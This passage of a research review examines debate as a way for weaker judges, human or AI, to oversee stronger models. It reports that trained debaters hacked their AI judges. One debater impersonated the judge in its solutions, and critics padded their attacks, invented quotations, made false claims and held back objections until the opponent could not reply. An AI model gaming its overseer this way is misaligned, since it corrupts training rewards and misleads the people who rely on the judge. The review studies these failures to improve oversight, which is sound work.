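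Another method tested was confidence-weighted voting, in which each judge's vote is weighted by their confidence rating. If two judges choose answer A with ratings of 30 and 40 and a third chooses B with a rating of 90, B wins by 90 to 70. With this rule, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both improvements were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

Carro and colleagues call weighted voting the most accurate of their protocols for human judges, and it did have the highest raw accuracy. But their significance test compares the same panels before and after a debate, so it shows that debate helped the panels, not that a panel is better than one judge. In the three experiments that supplied the panels, about 59% of people were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time by majority vote, which is almost exactly what the panels achieved.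 Voting therefore probably added about four percentage points, but with only 72 panels the margin of error is about 11 points. Weighted voting gave the right verdict in two more panels than simple voting did.

The results also depended on what the judges believed beforehand. In half of the panels, most members started with the right general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft exist. After the debate, these panels were right 83.3% of the time by simple majority, compared with about 70% for individuals who started with the right belief. Panels in which most members started with the wrong belief were right 41.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for individuals. Voting improved accuracy only among judges who were usually right, as the arithmetic predicts.

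Regrouping individual verdicts into panels is a fair way to study votes among people who never confer, and it requires no new experiment. However, a different choice of panels from the same people would have given somewhat different results. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over every possible panel of a given size, drawn from the four to eight verdicts they had collected on each question under each protocol. Voting improved accuracy under every protocol. For debate, confidence-weighted votes raised it from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

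This is a much larger proportional reduction in mistakes, and it is close to the 96% that three independent judges would reach if each were right 88% of the time. On these stories, judges seem to have made mostly different mistakes, which makes sense if they usually went wrong by overlooking a passage or misreading a speech. But there were only 47 questions, so 98% means about one wrong answer and 95% means a little over two.

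Khan and colleagues leave open whether voting corrected the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. If each judge sees a separate debate, an honest debater who misses the best quotation in one may find it in another. Researchers could separate these effects by giving one group of judges the same transcript and each judge in another group a separate debate on the same question. If most of the benefit came from separate debates, asking more people to read the same transcript would improve verdicts little for the extra effort.

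A cheaper option is to call in more judges only when the first one is unsure. In Khan and colleagues' results, this would mean extra judges for about a third of the questions. But judges may be unsure about the same questions for the same reason, in which case a panel would help least on those questions. Neither study reports how panels did on the uncertain questions alone.

### Talking it over

Carro and colleagues also let judges discuss the debate. After giving individual verdicts, 127 people joined online chat rooms with one to three other judges and a neutral coordinator, who encouraged everyone to take part and closed the room after three to ten minutes. The judges then gave individual verdicts again.

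The debate raised the judges' accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, but this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. After the judges talked to each other, accuracy was 62.2%, as six people had switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Their average confidence nevertheless rose during the discussion, from 65.8 to 71.1. Anyone who plans to filter verdicts by confidence should therefore collect the ratings before the judges talk.

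In a mixed version, each of 105 people discussed the debate with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, without being told who they were talking to. Each model had to argue for one of the two statements in contributions of at most 50 words. People's accuracy was 50.5% before the debate, 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion. Neither increase was significant, but confidence rose by another five points during the discussion.

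The mixed panels are a poor test of whether people and AI systems judge well together. The researchers had assigned the two models opposing statements, so the person heard a second, shorter debate instead of the honest opinions of two fellow judges. The discussions between people were more realistic, but they were brief, and the judges may have had little new information to share because they had all read the same transcript and were not allowed to look anything up. Discussion might be more useful if each judge had questioned the debaters separately or knew about a different part of the subject.

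### Juries against judge hacking

Panels could have a more specific use in training. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, calls for ways to prevent judge hacking. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, a diverse jury could limit judge hacking, because a trick that works on one kind of judge may fail on another. If the jurors share a bias, a majority vote preserves it, and adding more jurors with the same bias doesn't help.

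In a simple model, a panel of judges with independent blind spots is much more reliable than a single judge on claims picked at random. Suppose each judge has a blind spot covering 10% of the claims a debater could make, and judges everything else correctly. A majority of three judges will be wrong about 2.8% of claims, and a majority of seven will be wrong about roughly 0.3%.

A trained debater doesn't pick claims at random, though. If it can find one of the 2.8% and steer the debate there, it will beat the jury as reliably as a single judge. The jury makes such claims rarer and so harder to find, but how much this helps depends on how well the debater can search. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and his co-authors consider it crucial to test juries against the worst claims a debater could reach.

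The human experiments only partly test the argument. They support its warning about shared bias, since panels with a mistaken majority stayed below 50% after the debate. They provide much weaker evidence on whether diversity protects a jury, because Carro and colleagues formed their human panels from whoever had read the same debate and deliberately varied diversity only among AI judges. A panel of three also always has a majority on a yes-or-no belief, so including one person who disagrees may not change the result.

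The gains that Khan and colleagues found suggest that a group can correct individual mistakes even when its members are fairly similar. They chose their judges partly for agreeing with one another, which is a reasonable way to remove careless people when nobody can check the answers. But this also tends to remove a careful person who notices a mistake that everyone else makes, and someone recruiting a jury to resist judge hacking would want to keep that person.

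Neither study trained debaters to exploit human judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the debaters argued for fixed statements and didn't know the judges' beliefs. In the study by Khan and colleagues, an AI model chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts, but what persuades the model may not persuade people. A direct test would let debaters practise against one group of judges, then compare a jury of similar people with a mixed jury on the same debates.

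## What happens when AI models judge debates and are trained to win them?

The studies of human judges each collected a few hundred to a few thousand verdicts, but training a model takes many more. In one small training experiment from 2026, a run had about 100 updates and each update used 512 debates, so the run needed about 51,000 verdicts. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study averaged more than nine minutes per verdict. At that pace, judging one run would take about 7,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. The experimenters estimated the run's computing cost at $250.

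People can't give these verdicts in advance either, because the debates change as the model learns. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that an AI agent's single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which nobody could judge quickly. They expect developers to train the next AI models with rewards from current ones, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

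Irving and colleagues had planned for a judge model trained to predict people's verdicts. Most experiments with AI judges instead use an ordinary language model without that training, so its mistakes may be quite different from a person's.

### Help that depends on the task

The 2024 Google DeepMind paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested AI judges on 128 questions from each of nine datasets. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemini 1.5 Pro itself to the much smaller Gemma 7B. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

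The comparison with unaided judges was less favorable to debate. When the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, debate beat answering unaided for every judge except Gemma 7B. But all the judges did best when they could read the text themselves. On questions where nothing was hidden, such as those on mathematics, logic and science, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate.

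The researchers suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from copies of itself. They also point out that developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates, so extra training in judging might help, though they didn't test this.

In another test, the stronger model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Arguing alone as a consultant, it convinced the judge about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers and a few more of the right ones.

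That trade can leave overall accuracy unchanged and still improve training. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden, the stronger model chose correctly 84% of the time. At that rate, a five-point loss on right answers cancels out a 26-point gain on wrong ones. But the gap between the model's rewards for right and wrong answers would grow by 21 points, and training relies on that gap.

### A critic the judge can use

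*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, proposes a condition under which debate helps. In its experiments, a proposer model answers a problem, and a second copy of the model acts as critic, deciding whether it agrees and explaining why. A weaker judge then labels the answer correct or incorrect. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. Neither setup requires a model to defend an answer it would reject.

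The May experiments used programming problems and logic puzzles on grids. The same team, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, then added competition mathematics. They scored judges by macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision $P$ (how often the judge is right when using the label) with recall $R$ (how many of the answers that deserve the label receive it):

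$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect". The table's last column gives the percentage-point gain in ordinary accuracy when debate replaces consultancy.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Debate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
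| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 (not significant) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
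| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 (not significant) |

Debate did significantly better than consultancy in five of the eight rows. In the mathematics rows, consultancy was worse than showing the judge only the answer, because the proposer's defence persuaded judges to accept mistakes. For gpt-oss, debate only brought the judge back to where it had been with no arguments. The logic results and the first code result are much stronger, since debate beat both consultancy and the answer alone by a wide margin.

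A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to macro-F1 because it favors judges who use the two labels about equally often. If half the answers are correct, a judge who labels at random scores 0.50 by saying "correct" half the time but about 0.40 by saying it 90% of the time. Elasky and colleagues replied with the accuracy figures in the table and with a measure that gives any random judge zero. Debate still scored higher in the same five rows, but the gains in accuracy were smaller than those in macro-F1. For the larger Qwen pair in mathematics, debate gained 15.5 points in macro-F1 and 2.5 points in accuracy.

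The proposed condition for debate to work is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two code pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the answer. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone couldn't predict where debate would work.

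Elasky and colleagues give an example in which both parts held. A program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with $n$ points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total $s$. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the program rejected a request only if $s$ was below $n$. Without a critic, the judge worked through the problem's sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic was added, it pointed out the true minimum and suggested a test with $n=3$ and $s=3$, which is impossible because the total must be at least 5. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

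In another example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when $n$ was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that listed a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and confidently dismissed the objection.

It's less clear how much the successful judges checked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that in successful pairings judges checked claims in 78% to 100% of the transcripts reviewed, but these figures cover only verdicts the judge got right. In later figures for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics presumably err on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often just approved whatever the critic said.

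A critic's first message provided nearly all of the benefit. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairings where debate had helped in May. One independent critique may therefore be enough for labelling answers. But these critics were free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win, so the judge only had to use an honest second opinion, which is easier than withstanding a critic with a reason to mislead it.

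The gap in skill between judge and debater also matters. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), led by Joshua Engels, compared four games in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones: debate, the deduction game Mafia, a game about backdoors in code, and wargames. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, oversight succeeded most often in debate for a given gap in Elo rating, a measure of skill based on wins and losses. In all four games, it succeeded less often as the gap widened.

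### AI judges who already know the answer

Carro and colleagues showed their debates about unfamiliar science and technology to AI judges as well as to people. These are the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
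| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were significant, though two other small models also declined. The human judges improved, but they had started below 50% and had more room to gain. Most of the facts were probably in the AI judges' training data, so Gemini 3 Flash could gain at most seven points. The human judges' improvement therefore doesn't show that people are better than AI models at following a debate.

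Carro and colleagues also tried to give AI judges mistaken beliefs by instructing them to hold a certain view of the topic. When the assigned view was wrong, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results may reflect obedience to instructions more than prejudice. The judges were told to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model can resolve that conflict either way without any change in its underlying knowledge.

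Panels of AI judges did little better. Each panel had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and across all panels, half the copies were given the right view and half the wrong one. Majority voting raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not a significant increase. When the copies had to discuss the question until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority switched sides in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority, so discussion mostly spread the view that was already more common.

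Discussion helped in one setting, where panels of seven judges drawn from different models and assigned different personalities improved from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). A minority judge in these panels was more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, while the reverse was true in panels of seven identical models. This fits the idea that a jury needs members who make different mistakes. However, judges in the mixed panels differed in both model and personality, and Carro and colleagues didn't test majority votes among them, so it is unclear what caused the improvement.

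### Training the debaters

Researchers first trained debaters on questions about stories hidden from the judge. Ansh Radhakrishnan described early work of this kind in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, that work didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. The later study was the first to report such an improvement. Both studies assigned the debaters answers to defend, half of which were wrong. This training can teach a model to argue better but not to choose true answers, because the model has to defend whatever answer it receives.

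Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose. This is the full paper behind the post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton. Each round of training works as follows:

1. A generator, Alice, receives a competition mathematics problem. She reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. A critic, Bob, reads the solution and writes a critique. Bob is the same model as Alice with different instructions, and also reasons privately.
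3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward $r$ is the share of the eight verdicts in her favor, and Bob's is $1-r$. If six verdicts favor Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

The rewards adjust the model in both roles, but the judge stays unchanged throughout training. The researchers know the correct answers and use them only to measure progress. After training, they keep Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate.

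The study compared this with two alternatives. In the baseline, the judge sees Alice's solution with no critique. In the other, a program checks Alice's final answer against the known one, which shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect rewards. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

### How to detect a hacked judge

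Reward hacking means getting a higher reward by exploiting flaws in how someone measures success. When the reward comes from a judge, it amounts to judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues tracked it with the Matthews correlation coefficient. For a judge who does better than chance, this is $\sqrt{a\,b}$, where

$$a=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{correct})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{incorrect}),$$

$$b=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accept})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{reject}).$$

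Here $a$ is how much more often the judge accepts correct answers than incorrect ones, and $b$ is how much more often an accepted answer is correct than a rejected one. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose that 700 of Alice's 1,000 solutions are correct. At first the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones. Her average reward is 0.72 and the coefficient is 0.61. Alice then learns a trick that makes almost any solution look good, and the judge accepts 99% of the correct ones and 90% of the incorrect ones. Her reward rises to 0.96 and the coefficient falls to 0.22, although her mathematics hasn't changed.

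This also damages later training. Alice's incentive to be right, the extra reward $a$ she can expect for a correct answer, has dropped from 0.60 to 0.09, so she now has more to gain from improving the trick than from solving the problem.

Something like this happened in the baseline, where Alice began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's coefficient fell steadily, and Alice's accuracy peaked and then declined while her reward kept rising.

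With Bob present, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. These are the highest accuracies on problems the model hadn't trained on:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on verified answers, which is only two points in absolute terms. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. When nobody knows the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

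The evidence for the two points is weaker than it appears. The baseline figure combines three runs and the debate figure four, with different word limits and instructions, and only one run had verified answers. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They also trained the debaters with a learning rate a quarter of the baseline's, and used only half of each batch to train Alice. Slower learning alone could have delayed the hacking, but it's less likely to explain why the impersonation disappeared.

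The researchers made the task harder by stopping the judge from reasoning privately and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. This judge was much easier to fool. A rebuttal from Alice after Bob's critique helped it considerably, bringing its accuracy close to that of the stronger judge with a critique alone. The stronger judge had gained nothing from a rebuttal. This suggests that extra rounds matter more when the judge can't work out the answer for itself.

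In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and once she wrote that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon taught her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because that earned more reward. The researchers describe this as a mild test, and an instruction is much easier to override than a learned tendency.

### Critics who attack everything

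Bob's reward is higher whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, even if the answer is correct. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew steadily longer, and he soon won on almost every problem. The judge favored long critiques whether or not they identified a real error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

The same calculation explains why. If Bob's long attacks lead the judge to accept only 5% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, Alice's incentive to be right falls to 0.03, the difference between the two rates. The incentive would be zero if the judge rejected everything or accepted everything.

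Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a growing penalty for going over. All three limits gave similar results, and none made Bob honest. His standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but later he almost never conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as by asking whether a number had to be real. At 150 words he used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. Against the weakened judge he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question.

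Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts. Since they discard him after training, his lies matter only if they spoil Alice's reward. But they worry that a word limit low enough to prevent bluster could stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Barnes and Christiano's physics arguments, some of which needed dozens of steps, would not fit in 150 words.

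A similar experiment from 2026 had a worse outcome. It used easier mathematics problems, with Qwen3-30B as both debaters and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the version with a rebuttal, it also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

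The proposer's accuracy rose anyway, and with this judge it rose more than in training without a critic. Correct solutions must still have earned slightly more than incorrect ones. The experimenters ran each version only once and had put more effort into the instructions for debate, so they treat the gain as only a hopeful sign. Kenton and colleagues think the experiment's easy problems also help explain why its results differed from their own. The model could already solve most of these problems, so the experimenters had to cut its private reasoning short to leave room for improvement.

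Both experiments found that a critic rewarded for every rejection will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. The second team suggests penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. These remedies might restrict honest critics less than a word limit does.

It isn't certain that the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and concluded that the critic must be trained alongside the proposer. Another 2026 experiment imitated training by generating many drafts and keeping the most successful, and found that improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. Selecting drafts is a much weaker form of optimisation than training, so a fixed critic that copes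 with selected drafts might still fail against a proposer that has adapted to it over thousands of training steps.

Bob also seems better at recognising correct solutions than at conveying what he has found to the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for labelling solutions correctly, and he learned to do so well. When they instead rewarded him for leading the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

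### What a safety case would need from people

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), led by Marie Buhl, outlines one in which debate training helps make a system honest. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the argument needs a reward that people can trust. It also relies on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

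Convergence means training gets close to the equilibrium the theory describes. Kenton and colleagues looked for this by matching each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. After about 40% of training, neither side was clearly improving. That is consistent with an equilibrium, but the debaters could also have stopped improving before reaching one. Alice's accuracy was also still below the level it could reach with verified answers.

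Exploration matters because training can reward only what a model tries. If Alice never tries answering some kind of question honestly, no judge can teach her that honest answers win debates about it. Even if training reaches an equilibrium, obfuscated arguments could mean that the debater who wins isn't reliably the one who is right.

When an AI model's verdicts determine the reward, they need to agree with those of careful people, and those people need to be right. Developers can test the agreement by having people judge a sample of the debates. One test before training wouldn't be enough, and people would have to keep judging new samples as the debaters change. Within the first third of the baseline run, Alice was impersonating the judge in almost every debate, so a judge that passed at the start could have been failing soon afterwards.

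Even a person who couldn't follow the mathematics would easily notice some hacking, such as a solution that contained fake comments from the judge or a critique that was mostly capital letters. A false step in a plausible proof is much harder to catch, and the auditor would have the same difficulty as any other judge without expertise.

### What AI judges can tell us about human ones

Experiments with AI judges can show how models behave when trained under a set of incentives. A critic who gains from every rejection has a reason to mislead any judge, human or machine, so the failures with unlimited critiques could also occur in protocols with human judges. But the measurements are harder to apply to people. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge resembled the debaters in design and training, and the researchers warn that a person overseeing a far more capable system might fail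 in different ways.

For example, Bob exploited the AI judge's weakness for length, but people in the trial by Khan and colleagues judged short and long debates about equally well. Debaters trained against people would presumably drop the padding and look for something that persuades them. The 150-word limit might then be unnecessary, or might restrict length when the problem is something else.

In the human experiments, nobody had trained the debaters to beat the judges. The AI judge in the baseline also did reasonably well at first, and its verdicts got worse only after the model had practised on it. The 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues measured could therefore fall if debaters were trained on human verdicts, and experiments with untrained debaters can't show by how much.

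Kenton and colleagues suggest that the comparison with people may matter less than it seems. If developers use each generation of models to judge the next, experiments with AI judges directly test the arrangement they will rely on. People would then spend little time deciding individual debates and more time looking for signs that the AI judge is failing. The studies of human judges measured how well people decide debates, and they provide very little evidence about how well people can spot a failing judge.
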